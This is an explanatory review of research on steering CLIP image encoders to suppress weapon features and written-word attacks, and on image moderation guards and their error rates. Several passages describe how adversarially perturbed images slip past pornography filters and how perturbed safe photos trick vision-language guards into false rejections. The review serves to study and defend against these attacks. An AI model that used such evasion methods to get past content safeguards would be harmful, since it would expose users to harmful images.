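Safety fine-tuning changes an encoder permanently and can damage its general knowledge. Steering leaves the trained encoder unchanged and adjusts its activations, the numbers it computes while turning an image into an embedding, each time it runs. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a way to do this called Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), which finds the parts of an image encoder that respond to a rifle, for example, and weakens that response.

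They tested it on RoCOCO's danger captions, so the results concern false sentences about weapons, not harmful pictures.

### The encoder as a network of connections

Vi-CD works on vision transformers, the type of image encoder in most CLIP models. ViT-B/32, for example, cuts a picture into 49 square patches, turns each into a vector, and adds one more vector to represent the whole picture. These 50 vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between the vectors, and an MLP block, which processes each vector separately.

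The heads and blocks add their outputs to a running total, called the residual stream, and every later part of the encoder takes that total as input. Because the total is a plain sum, researchers can isolate what one part contributes to the input of another. Żukowska's team treat each contribution as a connection, for instance from one attention head in layer 2 to the MLP block in layer 7. To limit the number of connections, they give all the heads in a layer one shared input, which leaves about 2,000 in ViT-B/32.

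A circuit is a small set of connections that is enough for one task, such as recognising revolvers. The circuit is faithful if the encoder performs almost as well when only those connections carry information about the revolver.

### Testing connections by removing the object

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the search procedure that Vi-CD adapts, tests a connection by replacing its value with the one it has for a different input. Setting the value to zero instead could make the encoder fail for reasons unrelated to revolvers, because the connection may never be zero in normal use.

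In Vi-CD, the different input is the same photograph without the revolver. It comes from a dataset in which software cut the main object out of each photograph and filled the hole with plausible background. Swapping in values from the edited photograph removes the information about the revolver but keeps the information about the table it was lying on.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this field, gives the general formula for the effect of a connection from part i to part j:

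effect(i, j) = M(normal run) − M(run with the swapped value on i → j)

M measures how well the encoder does the task. For a CLIP model, Vi-CD uses the match between the image embedding and the text embedding of the right label. Suppose this score is 0.2800 and the threshold is 0.0005. The procedure drops a connection from the circuit if swapping it lowers the score to 0.2799, but keeps it if swapping it lowers the score to 0.2740. The search starts at the encoder's output and works backwards, leaving each dropped connection swapped while it tests the next.

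In an ordinary image classifier, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. In a CLIP-type model, the revolver circuit overlapped most with the circuits for rifles and assault rifles, and little with those for animals.

However, a different sample of revolver photographs produces a somewhat different circuit. Circuits for the same class typically had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. At 0.6, two circuits of 200 connections each share 150. Żukowska's team think that the encoder has several overlapping routes for the same task. The method may also contribute to the differences, since *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers disable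 the rest of the model. Steering a circuit could therefore miss some of the weapon signal if it takes a route outside that circuit.

### Subtracting the weapon direction

Once the team have a circuit, they work out which direction the weapon adds to the activations of each part. They take the activations for a picture with the weapon and for the same picture without it, scale both to length 1, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over many pictures. The result is a vector v. When the encoder processes a new picture, the steering step changes each activation h in the circuit:

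c = (h · v) / (|v|² + ε)

steered h = h − α × max(0, c) × v

Here c measures how much of v the activation contains, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and α sets the strength of the suppression. At α = 1, the step removes the activation's entire component along v.

For example, let v = (2, 1) and h = (3, 4). Then h · v = 10 and |v|² = 5, so c = 2. With α = 0.4, the step subtracts 0.4 × 2 × (2, 1) = (1.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.4, 3.2). The dot product with v falls from 10 to 6, a reduction of 40%.

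If h is (−3, 1) instead, c is −1, so max(0, c) is zero and the activation doesn't change. Without the max, the formula would add weapon features to an activation that points away from them.

Others have steered CLIP with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into separate features that are easier to interpret. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) did so with an encoder of the same size. Vi-CD differs mainly in that it tests connections to choose where to intervene.

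### The danger captions and the random control

The team tested an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on DataComp. They steered it with circuits for three weapons at α = 0.4, then repeated the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen connections. The table shows the results as percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Steering | R@1, circuit | R@1, random connections | RSMS, circuit | RSMS, random connections |
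|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.42 | 40.42 | 11.68 | 11.68 |
| Assault rifle | 42.36 | 41.69 | 5.15 | 9.09 |
| Revolver | 42.01 | 41.49 | 5.69 | 9.23 |
| Rifle | 43.47 | 41.95 | 4.86 | 8.79 |

Without steering, a danger caption ranked first for 584 of the 5,000 photographs. Steering with the rifle circuit reduced that to about 243, and the correct caption ranked first slightly more often.

But a good part of the improvement doesn't depend on the circuit. Steering the rifle circuit lowered RSMS by 6.82 points, and steering random connections lowered it by 2.89, or 42% as much. The share is 40% for the assault rifle and 41% for the revolver. Random connections also produced between half and two-thirds of the gain in R@1. Żukowska's team report this and accept that steering any set of connections has some general effect, but their statement that steering halves "safety violations" includes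 the reduction that random steering also produces. Compared with random steering, steering the circuits cut RSMS by 38% to 45%.

That remaining advantage is probably real, because the circuits beat the random results by 3.5 to 3.9 points, and those results had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.7 points across runs. But three runs are very few. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a paper on how circuits vary with their inputs, compared each of its circuits with 100 random sets of the same size.

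The random control is also hard to interpret. The team describe it as the same steering procedure on different connections, so it presumably still subtracts the weapon direction, only in less important places. Some of the random connections will also belong to the circuit by chance. Part of the 40% may therefore come from suppressing weapon features. The control also can't show that the weapon direction matters at all. To test that, the team would have to steer away from something harmless, such as golf balls. If that lowered RSMS just as much, the result would have little to do with weapons.

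Most users would notice only a small benefit. RSMS fell by 6.0 to 6.8 points, but R@1 rose by only 1.6 to 3.1, so more than half of the danger captions that no longer ranked first were replaced by another wrong caption. R@1 was higher with gentler steering. At α = 0.3, the rifle circuit had an R@1 of 44.33% and an RSMS of 5.59%.

### Traces of danger or an overlooked word

Żukowska's team think the embedding of an ordinary photograph contains traces of danger, which make it more similar to captions about guns. Steering removes these traces, and the captions then rank lower. Park and colleagues instead attribute the similarity to the replaced noun, which had little influence on the caption's embedding.

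Park's results count against the idea that harmless photographs contain traces of guns. If they did, a caption with "gun" in it should score higher than the same caption with a gap in that place, but it typically scored lower. This is only an average, so traces could still matter for some pictures, such as one of a man holding a long black umbrella. Park's team also didn't test the OpenCLIP model that Żukowska's team steered.

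Steering could work under either explanation, so its success doesn't settle the question. Suppose a photograph scores 0.300 with its true caption and 0.303 when "umbrella" is removed from that caption. Putting "gun" in its place lowers the score by 0.002, so the danger caption scores 0.301 and outranks the true one, even though the photograph contains no trace of a gun. If steering moves the photograph's embedding further from guns, adding "gun" might lower the score by 0.004 instead, and the danger caption would rank below the true one with 0.299.

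A positive c also does not prove that a photograph contains traces of a weapon. The vector v represents everything that disappears when software removes a rifle from a picture. That may include metal, straight edges, or a large object in the foreground, which are also found in many harmless photographs.

A third possibility is that, when nouns are swapped, the word "gun" moves the caption's embedding a fair distance but in a direction that hardly affects its similarity to images. Park's measure of a word's influence would not detect this, because it compares captions only with each other, and only after deleting a word. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found a similar effect with attributes. CLIP's image and text embeddings each record which attribute belongs to which object, but much of this information is lost when the model compares an image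 with a text.

A fairly easy experiment could distinguish between these explanations. For each photograph, researchers would score the true caption and three altered versions: one with a gap, one with "gun", and one with a harmless noun such as "pizza". They would also record how far each new word moves the caption's embedding and how much of the weapon direction the photograph contains.

If traces of danger are the cause, "gun" should score higher than the gap in the cases where the danger caption wins, and those photographs should have an unusually large component along the weapon direction. If Park's team is right, the gap should score higher even in those cases, and "gun" should barely move the caption. If "gun" moves the caption far but its score hardly changes, the problem is in the comparison.

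The researchers could then steer away from pizza. If this worked as well against "pizza" as weapon steering does against "gun", the idea of leftover traces would hold only if ordinary photographs were full of traces of pizza too.

### Misleading words written in pictures

Żukowska's team also used Vi-CD against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture or on an object in it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, traces the discovery of these attacks to researchers who stuck a handwritten label on an object and found that CLIP identified the object as whatever the label named. Such attacks are worrying for search because they require no calculation and no copy of the encoder.

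*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word. Each encoder had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 encoders, the note lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, but the drop varied widely between models. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, while a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION's two billion image-text pairs fell from 98.5% to 74.7%.

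To find the circuit for written words, Żukowska's team compared pictures with and without added text. They used 13 words that often fooled the encoder, such as "orange" and "church"; some other words, such as "projectile", never did. They had the encoder label ImageNet pictures and counted how often its first answer was the written word. The table shows these percentages before and after steering.

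| Text added to the picture | Written word is the first answer | Accuracy, pictures with the text | Accuracy, pictures without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words around the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The team chose the steering strength for each case to cut the attack's success by about 90%, so the more informative result is how much accuracy fell on pictures without any text. It fell by only 1.2 points with the steering for large text, but by 7.2 points with the steering for text around the border. Steering also didn't restore all the accuracy lost to the misleading word. With large text, it recovered about 15 of the 22 points.

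The starting figures for small words and borders in the main table look wrong. In the paper's breakdown by word, a dozen of these words succeeded on average about 39% of the time as large text, 61% as many small words and 67% around the border. The main table may have repeated the large-text figure for all three.

In the random control, steering connections outside the circuit hardly reduced the attack's success until the encoder's accuracy had started to collapse, and strong steering up to the middle layers sometimes made the attack more successful. Vi-CD therefore seems to have found a real route for written words. The evidence for a separate weapon route behind the RoCOCO errors is weaker, because the random control in that test gave much less clear support.

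Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, reached a similar result by switching off whole attention heads. They ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on text, then went down the list switching off those whose removal helped, stopping before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. This disabled at most 10.1% of the heads. In five OpenCLIP models, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, accuracy on one set of pictures with misleading words rose by 17 to 22 points.

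Hufe's team didn't test attacks designed to get around their defence. They call this infeasible because an attacker can't adjust written text through small, calculated changes, as they can with pixels. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works.

A search engine whose encoder can't read text is also worse at finding film posters, road signs and brands of coffee, because the words in those images help to identify them. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for uses where manipulation is a greater concern than reading text, which may not include most image search.

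In one example, CLIP gave a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it a 96.8% probability of being a banana. The defence, which reduces the encoder's attention to the text, raised the probability of "firearm" from 3.2% to 75.4% by making the encoder better at recognising the gun. Without it, a search engine might show such a picture to someone looking for fruit, though the example only involved choosing between two labels.

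### A weapon in the gallery

Suppressing weapon features does the opposite, which could make text-to-image search worse. Żukowska's team steered the embeddings of harmless photographs used as queries, and did not test a gallery that contains pictures of weapons. If a platform steered its gallery images, the embedding of a picture of a gunman in a kitchen would reflect the gunman less but still reflect the kitchen, so the picture could rank higher when someone searches for kitchens.

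Suppose the picture's embedding is (3, 4), where the first number stands for the kitchen and the second for the weapon. A search for "kitchen" has the embedding (1, 0), so the cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.60. If steering removes 40% of the weapon part, the embedding becomes (3, 2.4), with a length of 3.84, and the similarity rises to 0.78. The harmful picture now ranks higher for a benign query. Real embeddings don't separate the two features this neatly, but the example shows why a lower RSMS on captions is no reason to expect fewer harmful images.

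Legitimate searches for weapons would presumably suffer as well. R@1 on RoCOCO can't measure this loss, because weapons are rare in MS COCO.

The team also did not test pixel perturbations. The steering step is simple arithmetic, so an attacker with a copy of the steered encoder could include it when calculating a perturbation.

Extending the method to other dangers would require finding more circuits and deciding what to edit out of each picture. Software can remove a rifle from a photograph and fill in the background, but it is much harder to say what it should remove from a picture of a beating. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) avoids this problem by using no pictures. It breaks the weights of CLIP ViT-L/14 into separate directions and uses a language model to rate how closely each relates to seven kinds of unsafe content, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. It then removes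 the strongly related directions and reverses the moderately related ones. This covers far more than three weapons, but removing violence from a violent picture's embedding could still move it closer to benign queries.

Larger encoders also take a lot of computation to search, because Vi-CD has to test every connection at least once. ViT-bigG has 48 layers with 16 attention heads each. That makes about 40,000 connections by the same count, twenty times as many as ViT-B/32, and each test takes far more computation.

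## Screening images for harmful content

The defences described so far change how an encoder embeds pictures or look for unusual ranks. A platform can also check what each picture shows with an image guard, a classifier or vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) that labels pictures as allowed or not. Unlike a hub scanner, a guard is as likely to catch a violent picture that few people see as one that many do.

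### Upload, indexing and display

A platform can run a guard at three points.

| When the guard runs | What it checks | Who waits | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Each new picture, once | The uploader | Harmful uploads, before anyone sees them |
| Indexing | The whole gallery, again whenever the rules or the guard change | Nobody | Pictures from web crawlers, and old ones that an earlier guard missed |
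| Display | Only pictures about to appear | The person searching | Pictures that don't suit this query or this user |

Checking each picture once is practical. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeVision* that their guard takes 0.065 seconds to label a picture, or 0.313 seconds if it also writes an explanation. At those speeds, labelling one photograph for each of the 853 million listings in Mercari's three months of data would take about seven copies of the guard running continuously for three months, or 34 copies with explanations.

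Checking images at display can take far more computation than checking them at indexing. The hypothetical platform in the section on hub scanners has a million pictures and 100 million searches a day. One copy of SafeVision could label the whole gallery in about 18 hours, but checking ten results afresh for every search would take about 750 copies. It makes sense to label pictures at indexing, store the labels and look them up at display. The platform can then hide a flagged picture or, like Google's SafeSearch, only blur it.

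Stored labels can't take the query into account. A photograph of surgery suits a nurse who searched for it but not somebody looking for kitchens. Telling these cases apart requires a check when the image is about to be displayed, and that check has to be quick. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that a guard that gave only a label was about 150 times faster than one that wrote out its reasoning. The faster guard was better at judging a chatbot's answers but worse at judging images.

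### PolicyShiftGuard and its rivals

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a guard that lets the platform supply a written rule for each of seven categories: sexual content; violence, hate, terrorism and self-harm; regulated goods such as drugs; copyright and brands; cultural and religious sensitivity; privacy; and text in images. The guard answers "false" if the image breaks none of the rules, or "true" with the category it breaks.

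To make the guard follow the rules instead of reacting to anything that looks risky, Song's team trained it on the same picture under two different rules, one that blocks the picture and one that permits it. The penalty is

max(0, m − [s(blocking rule) − s(permitting rule)])

where s is the guard's score for the answer "true" and m is the gap that the training demands between the two scores.

The test of the guard used 265 pictures, each with several sets of rules, for 2,000 cases. The third column in the table gives a score for pairs of cases in which the picture is the same but a change of rule changes the right answer. A guard gets credit only if it answers both cases in a pair correctly.

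| Guard | Accuracy (%) | Score when the rule changes (%) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 50.6 | 5.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 10.5 | 3.30 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| People | 89.0 | – | – |

The 78.1% accuracy comes from a test that is much harder than ordinary moderation. All but three of the pictures are acceptable under some rules and not under others, whereas most uploads to a marketplace are photographs of things like sofas. It is more worrying that accuracy fell from 86.3% for the kinds of rules used in training to 69.9% for new kinds.

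SafeVision scored higher, at 92.0% and 91.3%, on two test sets that its team built, with 10 and 15 categories. The 10-category set contains only pictures on which four vision-language models agreed, which probably removed many of the hard cases, and SafeVision was built from one of those models. On UnsafeBench, a test set from another group, SafeVision's accuracy was 71.4%, about one point above GPT-4o's.

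Most papers report UnsafeBench results as an F1 score, which counts both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 × harmful caught / (2 × harmful caught + harmful missed + safe wrongly flagged)

PolicyShiftGuard's F1 is 64.1%. Newer guards do better. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports 84.7% for its own guard, PerceptGuard, and 75.2% for Shieldstral, a small guard that answers any yes/no question the platform asks about a picture.

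An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of harm. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, report an F1 of 89.0% for their guard on sexual images, but only 55.2% on self-harm and 50.6% on hate. They also labelled one set of images under five policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in the Global South, participants collected generated images they considered harmful. Google's ShieldGemma 2, with its default three categories, classified 55.5% of them as safe. Some of those misses may reflect a difference in standards rather than a failure to detect the content, but the participants would still have been exposed to the images.

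### Comparing a picture with known examples

A platform can also build a filter from image-to-image search. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, collected 500 neutral pictures, 500 pornographic ones and 500 suggestive ones. Their filter embeds a new picture, finds the closest of the 1,500 by cosine similarity, and gives the new picture the same label. The suggestive pictures act as a buffer for uncertain cases.

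Altered images can mislead image filters, including the commercial vision-language models that Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested. Croce's team therefore used a CLIP encoder with adversarial fine-tuning, the kind of training that also hindered Collisio. For each training picture x, the penalty is

the largest value of | f₀(x) − f(x + δ) |² for any small perturbation δ

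where f₀ is the original encoder and f is the one in training. Lowering it keeps the embedding of a perturbed picture close to where the original encoder put the clean one. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Encoder | Safe pictures labelled safe | Pornographic pictures labelled pornographic | The same after perturbation | Perturbed pornographic pictures labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
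| Ordinary CLIP | 89.4 | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.0 |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 88.6 | 92.2 | 75.0 | 18.6 |

The filter was useless against perturbed harmful pictures before the training but caught three out of four afterwards. The training made almost no difference on unaltered pictures.

Croce's team also tested the detector that LAION's makers use to find pornography in their datasets, a small classifier on top of ordinary CLIP embeddings. The team left the suggestive pictures out of this comparison.

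| Filter | Safe pictures passed | Pornographic pictures caught | Perturbed pornographic pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 28.2 |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 92.2 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| Both, blocking what either flags | 89.6 | 99.8 | 91.0 |

The attacker in these tests had the encoder but not the 1,500 labelled pictures or LAION's classifier. LAION's classifier caught nothing when the attacker also had access to it.

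The pictures in this experiment were both manipulated and harmful, a combination that the ranking experiments barely covered. But the experiment included no benign queries, so the results cover the content check and not the ranking. They also cover only pornography, and a few hundred examples might represent violence less well, since violent scenes vary more.

After adversarial training, the encoder was slightly worse than ordinary CLIP at finding other unaltered photographs of the same landmark in Oxford or Paris. It was also less accurate at labelling everyday images. A platform could avoid worse search results by keeping its usual encoder for ranking and using the retrained one only as a filter. Using two encoders also makes it less likely that a perturbation meant to raise a picture's rank will get it past the filter by accident.

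### When harmful pictures are rare

Test sets contain far more harmful pictures than most real collections. About 40% of the UnsafeBench test set is unsafe, according to *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on moderation for children. LAION's detector caught 99.6% of harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 1.8% of safe ones. The table applies these rates to a million pictures, for three different shares of harmful pictures.

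| Share harmful | Harmful pictures caught | Safe pictures removed | Share of removals that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 398,400 of 400,000 | 10,800 | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 9,960 of 10,000 | 17,820 | 35.9% | 52.7% |
| 0.1% | 996 of 1,000 | 17,982 | 5.2% | 10.0% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. But if one picture in a thousand is harmful, it removes 18 safe pictures for every harmful one, and its F1 falls from nearly perfect in the test to 10%.

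LAION probably discarded many safe images when it used the detector to remove 176 million images, about 3% of LAION-5B. If the same error rates applied, more than half of those images were safe. Losing safe images does little damage to a research dataset, but on a marketplace each one could be a seller's listing.

Protecting against perturbed pictures means removing even more safe ones. In the last row, adding the adversarially trained filter would raise the number of safe pictures removed from about 18,000 to 104,000. If 100 of the 1,000 harmful pictures were perturbed, the two filters together would catch about 65 more harmful pictures than the detector alone, with roughly 1,300 more safe pictures removed for each one. That might be acceptable for a children's site, but hardly for a general search engine.

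The false alarm rate depends on the pictures being screened. *KidsNanny* reports that the classifiers it compared passed about 99% of a large set of clearly safe images. However, that set deliberately excludes people, and classifiers probably make most of their mistakes on pictures of people at the beach, breastfeeding or receiving medical treatment. Even a 1% error rate would remove almost 10,000 safe pictures per million.

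Platforms can reduce the damage from mistaken flags by not treating every flag as final. Reviewing the roughly 19,000 flagged pictures in the last row by hand would take about 158 hours at half a minute each. A slower guard could check them first. SafeVision would take under two hours, including generating explanations, but this helps only if the two guards make different mistakes. Platforms can also blur flagged pictures instead of removing them, so that users can still click to see a picture that was flagged by mistake.

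Some guards give a score instead of a yes or no, so a platform could remove the worst pictures automatically and send borderline ones to reviewers. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that rates risk from 0 to 100. They then asked people which of two items was riskier, using a mixture of images, user requests and chatbot answers. When the guard's scores were at least 50 points apart, people agreed with its ordering 96.6% of the time. When the scores were less than 5 points apart, they agreed only 34.4% of the time, and many of the other answers were ties. Decisions close to a platform's limit will therefore look arbitrary to the people affected, wherever the limit is set.

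### Safe pictures that guards reject

Attackers can also cause wrongful removals on purpose. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of everyday scenes so that guards classed them as unsafe, though they still looked harmless to people. With realistic user requests, the attack's success rate reached 84% on Llama Guard 3 Vision, and the other three guards they tested were about as vulnerable.

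The victims would be ordinary users. Someone might download a picture of a street from a photo-sharing site, ask an AI service to edit it, and be told that it violates the rules on violent crime. Shi and colleagues expect people to lose trust in a service that keeps doing this, and perhaps to turn off its safety features where they can. Similarly, a seller's product photograph might never appear in a marketplace's search results. The researchers mostly tested pictures paired with a written request, but Llama Guard also rejected 75% to 78% of the altered pictures submitted without text, which is closer to a check at upload.

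The attack requires full access to the guard, and fewer than 4% of the altered pictures worked on a different guard. A platform that keeps its guard private is therefore much less exposed than one that installs a public model unchanged. Adversarial training also helps, but less than against disguised pornography. When Croce's team altered safe pictures so that a filter would classify them as pornographic, their adversarially trained filter still labelled 50.6% of them safe, compared with 1.0% for ordinary CLIP.

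The guards in Shi's experiment rejected at most 0.4% of the unaltered photographs. But Shi's team had selected photographs that Llama Guard already passed, and had replaced any request that set off a false alarm. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on how often guards refuse harmless requests, warns against taking near-zero rates from this kind of design as evidence that guards rarely block safe content.
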